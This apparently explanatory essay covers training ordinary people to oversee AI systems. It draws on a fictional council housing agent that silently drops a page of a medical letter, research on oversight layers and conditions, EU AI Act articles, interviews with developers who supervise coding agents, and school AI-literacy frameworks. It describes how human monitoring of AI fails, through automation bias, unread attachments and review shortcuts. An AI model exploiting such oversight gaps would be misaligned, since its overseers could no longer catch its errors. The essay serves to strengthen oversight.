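# Training Citizens to Oversee AI Systems: What to Teach and How to Test It

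## What citizen oversight of AI is

Citizen oversight of AI means that ordinary people, rather than AI specialists, watch what AI systems do and step in when the systems fail or threaten harm. These people may be employees who work with a system, members of a school or hospital board, jurors, voters or users. Their oversight matters partly because public institutions increasingly depend on algorithmic tools in policing, welfare and recruitment, as *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) points out.

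A town council might use an AI agent to screen applications for housing. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases and email, without a person approving each step. The council's agent opens every application and its attachments, compares them with council records, places the household in a priority band and drafts the decision letter, which a housing officer then approves. One applicant has a lung disease and attaches a two-page letter from her doctor. The agent processes only the first page, so it misses the recommendation for a ground-floor flat. It places her two bands too low and drafts a decision letter in which nothing looks out of place.

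Several people could notice this error or do something about it, but few could do both.

| Person | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her own papers and the final letter | Ask for a review |
| The housing officer | The application, the attachments and the agent's recommendation | Change this decision and report the fault |
| The head of the housing service | Monthly totals, such as the number of medical priority awards | Suspend the agent |
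| The supplier's engineers | Logs of what the agent opened and skipped | Repair the fault |
| A councillor on the housing committee | Staff reports and residents' complaints | Question the head of service, or vote to end the contract |

The applicant is most likely to suspect a mistake, because she knows what the second page contains, but she cannot correct it. The head of service can stop the agent altogether but would probably never open her file. Only the officer has both the evidence and the power to correct her case, provided the officer opens the attachment.

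This council is fictional, but some real ones are similar. Newham, the London borough with the most households in temporary accommodation in England, has built a prototype that shortlists 20 suitable households for each property, and officers review every match. It was 89.2 percent accurate in trials, according to Jessel's *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*. The borough's head of AI said the existing method, staff using spreadsheets, was under 60 percent accurate, and hoped to begin live testing of the prototype in July 2026. If accuracy means the share of matches that are correct, the tool could be a large improvement, but about one suggestion in nine would still be wrong, and officers would have to catch it. Newham Council also promises residents that a trained officer makes or reviews any decision affecting their rights or access to services, and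 that they can ask for a person to look at it again.

The value of such promises depends on working conditions. *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital, the UK housing ministry's digital team, describes a three-month test, with nine councils, of a tool that drafts personal housing plans. Officers remained responsible for reviewing, editing and approving every output. The team also found that officers already relied heavily on templates because of time pressure, and had little capacity to tailor plans or return to them. An article in Local Government Lawyer warns that if AI is used in reviews of homelessness decisions, the reviews may stop working as a genuine check and become another barrier for applicants.

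### AI literacy and human oversight

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand, use and critically judge AI systems. The common definition comes from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which describes a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, from conference papers to university syllabi, and sorted the recurring ideas under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. The competencies include telling which technologies use AI and knowing which problems suit AI and which call for human skills. They left out programming because most people who meet AI in daily life will never need it and it puts many learners off.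 Research on teaching non-specialists was thin at the time (their first search found 18 papers and eight projects), and they offered the framework as a starting point for discussion.

In human oversight, people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields. Under this definition, oversight aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

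A person can have AI literacy and still be unable to oversee an AI system. Even if the housing applicant has taken an excellent course, suspects that an AI system sorted her application, and knows that such systems sometimes lose part of a document, she cannot see which pages the agent processed or change her band. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs access to the relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. The officer has the information and the authority, but an officer with four minutes per file may never reach page two, even with a good understanding of AI. Someone who knows little about AI, but knows the housing rules and reads doctors' letters carefully, would catch this particular mistake.

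The definition is hard to apply to citizens. Gaube and colleagues hold that an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. A voter who reads about the housing agent meets none of these conditions. Xie and Cullen, by contrast, want oversight to be a capacity spread through society, so that people in many roles, without identical expertise, recognise when a system has exceeded reasonable bounds.

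The two views are partly compatible. Residents who complain and councillors who ask awkward questions supply information that designated overseers may lack. But noticing a problem reduces harm only if someone with authority hears about it and acts. A citizen overseer, in the broad sense, is a non-specialist who oversees AI as a user, worker, juror, board member or voter. People in these roles can achieve vastly different amounts, and a course that ignored the difference would lead most of its students to expect more influence than they will have.

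### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate with hospital examples. *Real-time oversight* concerns single outputs, such as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. *Systemic oversight* concerns the system's behaviour over many cases, such as when a designer sees that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations, such as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

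In the council, the housing officer works in the real-time layer. The head of service works in the systemic layer, perhaps with an analyst and the supplier's engineers. Whoever checks that the council is meeting its duties under housing, equality and data protection law works in the compliance layer. People in each layer can see different faults. If medical priority awards fell by a third in the month the agent arrived, the drop would be visible in the monthly totals but not in any single file. An officer who handles 20 files a day is also unlikely to notice unfairness between groups, such as the agent ranking one group of families slightly lower than the rest.

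Information has to pass between the layers. If an officer corrects the applicant's band but tells nobody, the agent will misread the next two-page letter in the same way. Splitting up the work can also make it unclear who is responsible, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI models or agents interact, and that developers would then have to provide part of the protection through guardrails put in place before deployment.

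### Errors and reliance

The misread letter is a *silent error*, meaning a fault in AI work that triggers no warning and passes routine checks. The form is complete, and the band is one the council uses. An officer who approves the case because the agent is usually right shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rejecting everything would be no better, because the officer would repeat all the agent's work and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

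Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues of a problem until they have enough evidence to intervene. Two rates describe their performance. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs they flag. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 applications in a month and gets 50 wrong. The officer flags 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so the hit rate is 60 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. The officer then has 125 files to look into, fewer than a quarter of which contain an error, and 20 households still end up in the wrong band.

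Either figure alone is easy to game. An officer could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every file, but this would save no work. Approving every file would raise no false alarms and be right 95 percent of the time, but it would catch nothing.

### Who needs to learn what

The people around the housing agent fall into three groups of learners. *All citizens* need to know enough to recognise that an AI system may have shaped a decision, to question it and to take a complaint to the right place. *Assigned overseers*, such as the housing officer and the head of service, watch a particular system and have some power over it, so they need practice with that system and its typical errors. *Technical guardians* have in-depth training and test, audit and monitor AI systems on the public's behalf. A guardian might give the agent a few hundred made-up applications with long attachments and compare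 its decisions with the correct ones.

"Technical guardian" is a label, not an established profession. The nearest existing work is AI assurance, which evaluates whether AI systems behave safely, fairly and as intended. More than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in the UK, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association techUK. Yet the field has no agreed competency framework, clear career pathways or professional body. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* committed the British government to convening a consortium that would work towards a future profession. The consortium launched in June 2026, and its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a map of the skills each assurance role needs.

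The position in the United States is no more settled. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that it "describes a profession that does not exist." Some certificates are still available. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that ISACA, a training and certification body, already offers credentials in AI audit, AI risk and AI security management and plans one in AI governance for early 2027. It is hard to know what such a certificate proves because, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match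 the development team role for role. If Chiodo is right, no single course will prepare one person to do a whole audit, and the realistic aim is to train members of a team.

### The proposal and its rationale

The proposal is a single educational track for all three groups, with a shared base and deeper study for those who specialise. It would combine technical training in how AI systems work and fail; non-technical training in law, ethics and civic procedure; and environmental training about the natural world and people's effects on it.

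*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a design for a university course, argues for joining the first two. It rejects teaching that covers only principles or only tools. Students learn the technical foundations, a classification of how systems fail in operation, and the relevant law and policy. They finish with a project in which they consult the people a system affects, assess its risks and prepare regulatory documents. The paper concedes that curricula alone cannot guarantee responsible AI, because incentives and institutions matter too.

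Xie and Cullen argue that education is the "more durable and economical foundation" for human oversight of AI. They write that laws and guidelines call for oversight but assume people already have the awareness it takes. AI literacy teaching helps people operate within existing systems but does not equip them to question or redirect those systems. Technical and legal safeguards need constant, costly revision as the technology changes, and they lose their effect if human judgment does not grow alongside them. A person who has learned to pause, question and examine motives can apply those habits to the next system. Xie and Cullen would begin in general schooling, use scenarios and deliberation in professional training, and keep adults up to date through lifelong learning.

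Xie and Cullen's argument is theoretical. They have not tested it on learners, and they give no figures comparing the costs of teaching and of revising safeguards. The claim of durability seems right for only some content. A habit of opening the attachment before approving the file should outlast several generations of software. Knowledge of what AI does badly goes out of date quickly. In 2020 Long and Magerko listed creativity and knowledge transfer among the things humans did better, and a course built on that list would need rewriting today. In *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, Choung, David and Seberger (2023) doubted whether earlier literacy campaigns were still relevant once ChatGPT arrived. The lifelong learning that Xie and Cullen recommend is itself a form of repeated revision, and people who rely on AI can lose the skill needed to check it.

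Xie and Cullen expect educating citizens to reduce dependence on external auditing. Choung and colleagues see governments, companies and citizens as jointly responsible for governing AI. They call it "unrealistic and even unfair" to rely purely on citizens, and think that doing so could eventually amount to negligence. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations can blame failures on individual overseers who never had the means to prevent them. The housing officer with four minutes per file could easily be blamed in this way, and a training certificate would make it easier to blame the officer.

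The environmental strand has the least support. Xie and Cullen count systems thinking, the recognition of interconnections and long-term consequences, among the capacities that oversight needs, and they mention environmental management as one of the fields that AI is entering. But the school subjects they would build on are critical thinking, media literacy and ethics. They do not establish whether studying a river catchment would make anyone better at spotting a misread doctor's letter, which is a question about transfer, the use of training on new tasks, systems or settings.

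## Working out what an overseer must be able to do

A course works better if its designer starts from the overseer's job rather than from a list of AI topics such as machine learning, bias and privacy. The housing officer, for example, needs to know that the council's agent sometimes drops pages from long attachments, and how to check for this quickly. A lecture on neural networks probably wouldn't teach either of these things.

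To work from the job, the designer picks one system and one person who oversees it, and asks five questions:

- What does the system do, and how does it go wrong?
- What harm could follow?
- What information does the overseer receive?
- What can the overseer do about a fault?
- How much time is there?

After each answer, the designer asks what the overseer must know and be able to do. The course has to teach these competences.

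A template by Gaube and colleagues covers much the same topics. It has headings for the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failures, and the overseers' abilities and authority. It then divides oversight into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The template is meant for documenting and checking oversight arrangements, and Gaube and colleagues have not tested it for planning courses.

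In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore has to check the sound and the transcript, and set the score aside if either is bad. A general lesson on AI bias could easily leave out these checks.

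Gaube and colleagues also found that filling in the template properly required people who knew the work, people who knew the technology and people who knew AI governance. The designer of a course for housing officers would need to work with at least one experienced officer and one of the supplier's engineers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowing what to do is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if the person has four things:

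- *Causal power*: the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button is broken.
- *Epistemic access*: sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- *Self-control*: the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it.
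- *Fitting intentions*: intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

All four come in degrees. An "effective" overseer is one who is effective enough for the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, so a designer who needs a pass mark will have to get it from another source.

On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. This matters because organisations may blame overseers for failures they had no means to prevent. If the officer's software never displayed the second page of the doctor's letter, the officer lacked epistemic access and was not responsible for missing it, even if certified. Overseers may sense this themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less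 knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

Competence is not one of the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues accept that a competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well, and they think someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. But a skilled person can still be in a job where effective oversight is impossible.

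### What training can supply

Sterz and colleagues conclude from analysis that training could in principle help with all four conditions, but they say parts of their scheme still need considerable empirical research. Training seems likely to help much more with some conditions than with others.

Training helps least with causal power. The supplier has to build an override, and the employer has to give the overseer permission to use it. The overseer can then practise using it on a course, so that they don't have to search for the right menu. For people outside the organisation, causal power has to come from the law, for example through a right to contest a decision.

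Epistemic access depends on both the course and the workplace. A course can teach how a system tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw system errors during training got better at identifying them later, though they note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. The supplier still has to provide readable inputs, logs and explanations, and the employer has to allow enough time to read them.

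An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Training might help people notice sooner that their attention is slipping, but only the employer can shorten the shift or change the task.

On fitting intentions, a course can explain what the role requires, but it cannot remove a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties clash if the only way to prevent unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, says designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more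 likely.

People who expect to account for their decisions may take more care, but Sterz and colleagues warn that they may also leave a wrong output alone if overriding it means filing a report they would struggle to justify. A council that demanded a written reason for every override but none for approvals would push its officers towards approving outputs, regardless of what they had learned on the course.

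An employer should therefore settle what access, authority and time overseers will have before sending anyone on a course. If the officer will still have four minutes per file after the course, the employer should change the workload first.

### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of these duties into law. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from *deployers*, the organisations that use them. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, including many used in recruitment, public services and medical devices.

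Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and thereby prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its assigned overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
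- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list concerns epistemic access and causal power. The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. An officer who could define automation bias might still approve the decision based on half a doctor's letter. Sterz and colleagues think it is odd to single out this bias, since exhaustion, motivation and many other biases also affect oversight. They also note that the list requires overseers to understand outputs but does not mention inputs. In the housing case, the fault was in the input, because the agent never processed page two.

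Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring trained overseers, and it rightly requires authority as well as training. It does not specify which competences are necessary or how to test them. Neither article deals directly with overseers' intentions, although Sterz and colleagues see the Act's penalties as a strong incentive to comply.

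Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader because it covers AI systems of every risk level. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The measures must take account of people's existing knowledge, the setting and the people the system will be used on. Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

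The duty remains mandatory. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it an "obligation of means", so organisations must make an effort but need not achieve a result. An employer that did nothing would be in breach, but one that ran a suitable course might well comply even if some staff learned little. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives that take account of existing competence frameworks, possibly including one for schools. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, but it gives tenants, patients and voters no claim to training.

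The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but did not change their wording. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The preamble's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

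Article 14 may also require less for some products. The Omnibus allows limits on it where a product's safety law gives equivalent or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This provision does not apply to Article 26.

As of December 2026, only the weakest of the three articles applies. Employers preparing for the later dates can use Articles 14 and 26 as a course outline, but these articles don't set a standard of competence.

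### What people who supervise agents actually do

The law describes what overseers should be able to do, but few studies examine what they do in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used AI agents at work at least weekly. Most had programmed for seven years or more. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight work, two of which take place before the agent starts.

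*Control in advance* means setting limits and giving standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly improved a file that explained the project to the agent. Others accepted the default settings.

*Co-planning* means agreeing on an approach with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces that are easy to check. Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give. Agents did not reliably fill in requirements that a colleague would take for granted, such as security.

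*Real-time monitoring* was rare. Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer said they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

*Review afterwards* was the work they discussed most. It was hard because they had not written the code themselves, and each correction could introduce changes elsewhere, so they had to review everything again. Some read every line of code for important systems. Many took shortcuts:

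- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The last of these is the most worrying, because the developers relied on the agent most where they were least able to check it. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

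Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That description seems right, but the interviews cannot show whether the shortcuts are safe, because nobody measured how many errors got through.

Article 14 covers only part of this work. It lists monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping, which all concern a system that is already running or has produced an output. It does not mention setting limits beforehand or dividing a task so that someone can check it, though the developers spent much of their effort on these tasks. Its stop button matters, but the developers also had to know how to restart the work with better instructions. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between legal duties of oversight and the shortcuts that make agents worth using.

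The comparison has limits. Ordinary coding tools are generally not high-risk systems, so the developers were not ignoring Article 14. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers. When they were interviewed in July and August 2025, the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. With longer tasks, watching the agent work may become more important but less practical.

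Even so, a course for people who supervise agents should cover the work done before the agent starts. The head of the housing service could require the agent to record how many pages of each attachment it processed, and to pass the case to an officer if any are missing. This would catch the error in the doctor's letter more reliably than asking officers to be vigilant.

### A worked example: head scans

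Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI tool to check head scans for bleeding and other urgent problems. Here are the answers to the five questions for the radiologist who reads the scans.

| Question | Answer | What the radiologist must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool do, and how does it go wrong? | It marks suspicious areas, gives a probability, moves urgent scans up the queue and drafts a report. It does worse if the patient moved or has had surgery, and calcium deposits can confuse it. | Recognise a scan on which the tool is unreliable |
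| What harm could follow? | A missed bleed delays treatment. A false alarm can lead to needless treatment, and many false alarms make staff ignore alerts. | Judge what would happen to this patient if the tool were wrong |
| What information is there? | The scan, the tool's marks and score, earlier scans and details about the patient | Read the scan independently and weigh the tool's output against the other evidence |
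| What can the radiologist do? | Ignore or override the tool, look again, reorder the queue, ask for a second opinion or alert the surgical team | Carry out each action and know which findings need an urgent call |
| How much time is there? | The work is continuous, with a heavy caseload and interruptions. | Do all of this at normal working speed |

The hardest case is a bleed that the tool misses. The scan stays unmarked and low in the queue, so nothing prompts the radiologist to look harder. "Examines an unmarked scan as thoroughly as a marked one, even late in a busy shift" describes the competence needed here better than "understands the limits of AI", because an examiner can watch for it and a teacher can set exercises on it.

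The template doesn't specify the number of minutes per scan, so a course designer would have to measure that on the ward. The time limit would make a large difference to the course, because a radiologist who finds every bleed in an untimed exercise may miss some at the pace the hospital expects.

Most of what the radiologist needs comes from years of medical training, and only a little is specific to the tool, so a general course on AI could not prepare a layperson to oversee AI that reads head scans.

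People in the systemic and compliance layers need different skills to oversee the same tool. Senior radiologists and safety staff, who might review its results weekly or monthly, watch for changes in the number of alerts, clusters of overrides and odd results after a software update. They have to tell a real decline from random variation, and they can suspend the tool. Compliance officers and regulators compare its record with its approved use, and regulators can restrict or withdraw approval. Both groups need to know about statistics, incident investigation and regulation more than they need to read scans quickly. They depend on the radiologist using the tool to record disagreements with it, so the radiologist needs to be able to do that too.

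Laypeople can oversee some systems very closely. Gaube and colleagues also apply their template to insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. The overseer is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent or school nurse. The overseer compares the pump's readings with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, does a finger-prick test if the two don't match, and can override the dose or switch the automation off. The patient has good information and full authority over one narrow system. A short, specific course could plausibly prepare someone for this, though the example only describes the oversight and includes no test of training.

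### Ten competences

The table below lists the competences an overseer needs, drawn from the housing, head-scan and insulin examples, the developers' experience and the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Each is an action that an examiner could observe. The list is a starting point for design, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

"Basic" means that the learner can apply the competence to a simple, everyday example. "Full" means that they can apply it to a real system, under realistic conditions and within the limits of their role. A dash means that the group does not need the competence. Assigned overseers need the full level only for the systems they oversee, and someone who handles single cases may need less of competence 8 than a head of service. Some citizens will need more than the table shows. For example, a parent in charge of an insulin pump has the duties of an assigned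 overseer without the formal title.

| | Competence | All citizens | Assigned overseers | Technical guardians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether an AI system shaped a decision, and finds out who is responsible for it | Full | Full | Full |
| 2 | Describes what a given system does, what goes into it and how it is known to fail | Basic | Full | Full |
| 3 | Sets limits for an AI agent before it starts, and divides the task into parts that someone can check | Basic | Full | Full |
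| 4 | Compares an output with the original material and points out anything missing or misread | Basic | Full | Full |
| 5 | Finds planted errors at normal working speed without flagging many correct outputs | – | Full | Full |
| 6 | Names the parts of an output that he or she cannot judge, and gets help before approving it | Basic | Full | Full |
| 7 | Overrides, pauses or stops a system by the correct route, and gives the reason | Basic | Full | Full |
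| 8 | Uses figures from many cases to spot a change over time or a difference between groups | Basic | Full | Full |
| 9 | Reports a fault, with evidence, to someone who can act on it | Full | Full | Full |
| 10 | Builds a set of test cases with known answers and measures how often a system fails | – | Basic | Full |

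## What existing AI curricula teach and leave out

Most published AI curricula are either frameworks for schools or courses for adults who want to work on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. International organisations write the frameworks, which aim to give every pupil some AI literacy. Nonprofits and student groups run the courses. Neither was designed to train overseers, so a course designer has to check how much of each is useful for the ten competences.

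### The AI Literacy Framework

The AI Literacy Framework, published as the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), covers primary and secondary education. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented it on 18 June 2026. It is not binding, and it contributes to the media and AI literacy part of the PISA 2029 tests. Articles that count 22 competences describe the draft of May 2025. The final version has 19, in four domains:

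- *Engage with AI* (seven competences): recognising AI, judging its outputs, and understanding its biases and its use of resources
- *Create with AI* (four): using AI to develop one's own ideas, with attention to copyright
- *Manage AI* (four): deciding whether to use AI, and dividing work between people and AI
- *Shape AI* (four): investigating, evaluating, designing and improving AI systems

Pupils start with Engage, then study Create and Manage at the same time, and finish with Shape. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and each level has a classroom activity. The levels don't correspond to ages, because pupils start with different amounts of experience.

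Three of the competences are close to oversight. One of them, Engage 3, is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected", which is nearly a definition of appropriate reliance. Beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. Intermediate pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check AI-generated restaurant suggestions against other sources to find any that are outdated or made up. Advanced pupils check several AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

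Manage 4 is "Monitor and evaluate AI use throughout a problem-solving process." Pupils watch short videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. Advanced pupils use AI tools to make a public awareness campaign, for example on food waste. They pause to compare the output with their goals, and reassign tasks if the output is misleading.

Shape 2 is "Evaluate AI systems using defined criteria, expected outcomes, test cases and user feedback." Beginners decide what would make a music recommender successful, then compare its suggestions for users with different interests. Advanced pupils question a partner about an AI tool the partner has proposed and fill in a model card, a short document describing a system's purpose, users and limits.

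The activities sometimes cover less than the titles suggest. Shape 2 mentions test cases, but pupils don't write any in its three activities. The restaurant exercise comes closest to practice in finding faults. A teacher could easily add a restaurant that has closed and count how many pupils notice, but the activity doesn't include this.

### How the framework compares with the ten competences

The table below matches each competence with the closest content in the framework. The matches are judgements based on the framework's published competences and activities. Nobody has measured what pupils learn from them.

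| | Competence | Closest content in the framework | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether AI shaped a decision, and who is responsible | Spotting AI in devices, apps and social media (Engage 1) | Finding out who is responsible |
| 2 | Describes a system, its inputs and its failures | Reading model cards; describing a tool's purpose, inputs and limits (Shape 1) | Little |
| 3 | Sets limits for an agent and divides the task | Dividing a project between people and AI; setting checkpoints (Manage 3 and 4) | Limits on what an agent may do |
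| 4 | Compares an output with the original material | Checking outputs against trusted sources (Engage 3) | Checking that the system processed everything it received |
| 5 | Finds planted errors at working speed | None | All of it |
| 6 | Names what he or she cannot judge, and gets help | Giving people the tasks that suit human strengths (Manage 3) | Recognising gaps in one's own knowledge |
| 7 | Overrides, pauses or stops a system | Discussing when to override a self-driving car (Manage 4) | Doing it, by the correct route |
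| 8 | Uses figures from many cases | Exploring why facial recognition performs differently across groups (Engage 6) | Spotting a change over time |
| 9 | Reports a fault to someone who can act | None | All of it |
| 10 | Builds test cases with known answers | Test cases, in the title only (Shape 2) | An activity in which pupils build them |

The gaps at competences 5 and 10 matter little in a school framework, because most citizens don't need either. The gap at competence 9 is more serious, because every citizen and overseer needs to be able to report a fault. No competence in the framework requires pupils to make a complaint, request a review or find out who can correct a decision. Pupils make posters about AI myths and propose design changes to a library tool. This is good practice in explaining and designing, but the housing applicant has to work out that the council is responsible for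 her band, and write to it with the second page of the doctor's letter attached. A single lesson built around a fictional decision letter could begin to teach these skills.

AI agents are also nearly absent. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), defines them in its glossary but doesn't mention them in any of the 19 competences. In most of the activities, pupils judge a tool's output, such as a text, an image or a recommendation. Overseeing an agent is a different problem because it may already have acted, for example by sending 40 letters, before anyone checks.

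The framework does cover stopping in its description of problem solving, where pupils may limit or end their use of an AI system if it proves unreliable. A blog post with the same title as the framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), describes refusing or limiting AI as a choice that can be responsible and informed. These passages are about a person's own use of a tool and would not help someone who had to halt a system run by an institution.

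Some of the content could also mislead an overseer. The framework lists critical thinking and originality among the things AI only simulates. Pupils may conclude from this that AI errors will look thoughtless, but the decision letter in the housing case was wrong despite being well written and consistent.

Pupils will probably learn less than the framework covers. The OECD and European Union accept that teachers cannot treat every aspect in equal detail and encourage them to choose. They also expect Shape AI, which has most of the content on testing systems, to need extra support and time in some places, so busy schools may drop it first. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, and many wanted a less positive picture of AI and clearer levels of progress. Their response is good evidence that teachers and others want such a framework, but only tests on pupils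 could show whether it makes them better at judging AI.

### Other frameworks for the general public

UNESCO published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* summarises its four parts: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. The human-centred part encourages students to understand and assert their agency in relation to AI, which could include questioning a decision that an AI system has shaped. The parts on techniques and design come closest to describing a system and its failures. These headings are broad enough to cover almost any oversight lesson, but curriculum designers would have to write the lessons themselves.

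The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has guidelines with a more political slant. *Guidelines for developing and promoting the human dimension for AI literacy* (Holmes, Persson and colleagues) divides AI literacy into technological, practical and human dimensions. The human dimension concerns the effects of AI on people, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has 18 principles. One, "Human responsibility in the democratic control of AI systems", is that human oversight and democratic governance are essential to accountability, transparency, fairness and the protection of rights. Another is choosing when not to use AI.

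These guidelines are strongest where the AI Literacy Framework is weak. They cover policing, courts, healthcare and the rule of law, so a class that studied them would be more likely to learn that a public body has to answer for its decisions. They also call for ethical consideration at every stage of a system's life, including monitoring and decommissioning, so they partly address how to stop a system, which other curricula neglect. But the principles describe what people should understand and value, so a teacher would have to turn "human responsibility in the democratic control of AI systems" into a task before marking pupils on it. For example, pupils could draft a councillor's questions to the head of the housing service.

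*AI Literacy for All* (2024), a university curriculum, is meant for everyone from middle-school pupils to graduate students, with different topics for each group. It covers technical content, ethics, policy and the future of work. In the technical part, computer science students cover all 24 learning outcomes, adults retraining for work 14, and members of the public taking civic education six. Only the computer science students learn to evaluate the large models on which many AI tools are built. Leaving this out is reasonable for the public, but adults who will supervise AI at work also need some idea of how to test a system.

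### Courses for people entering AI safety

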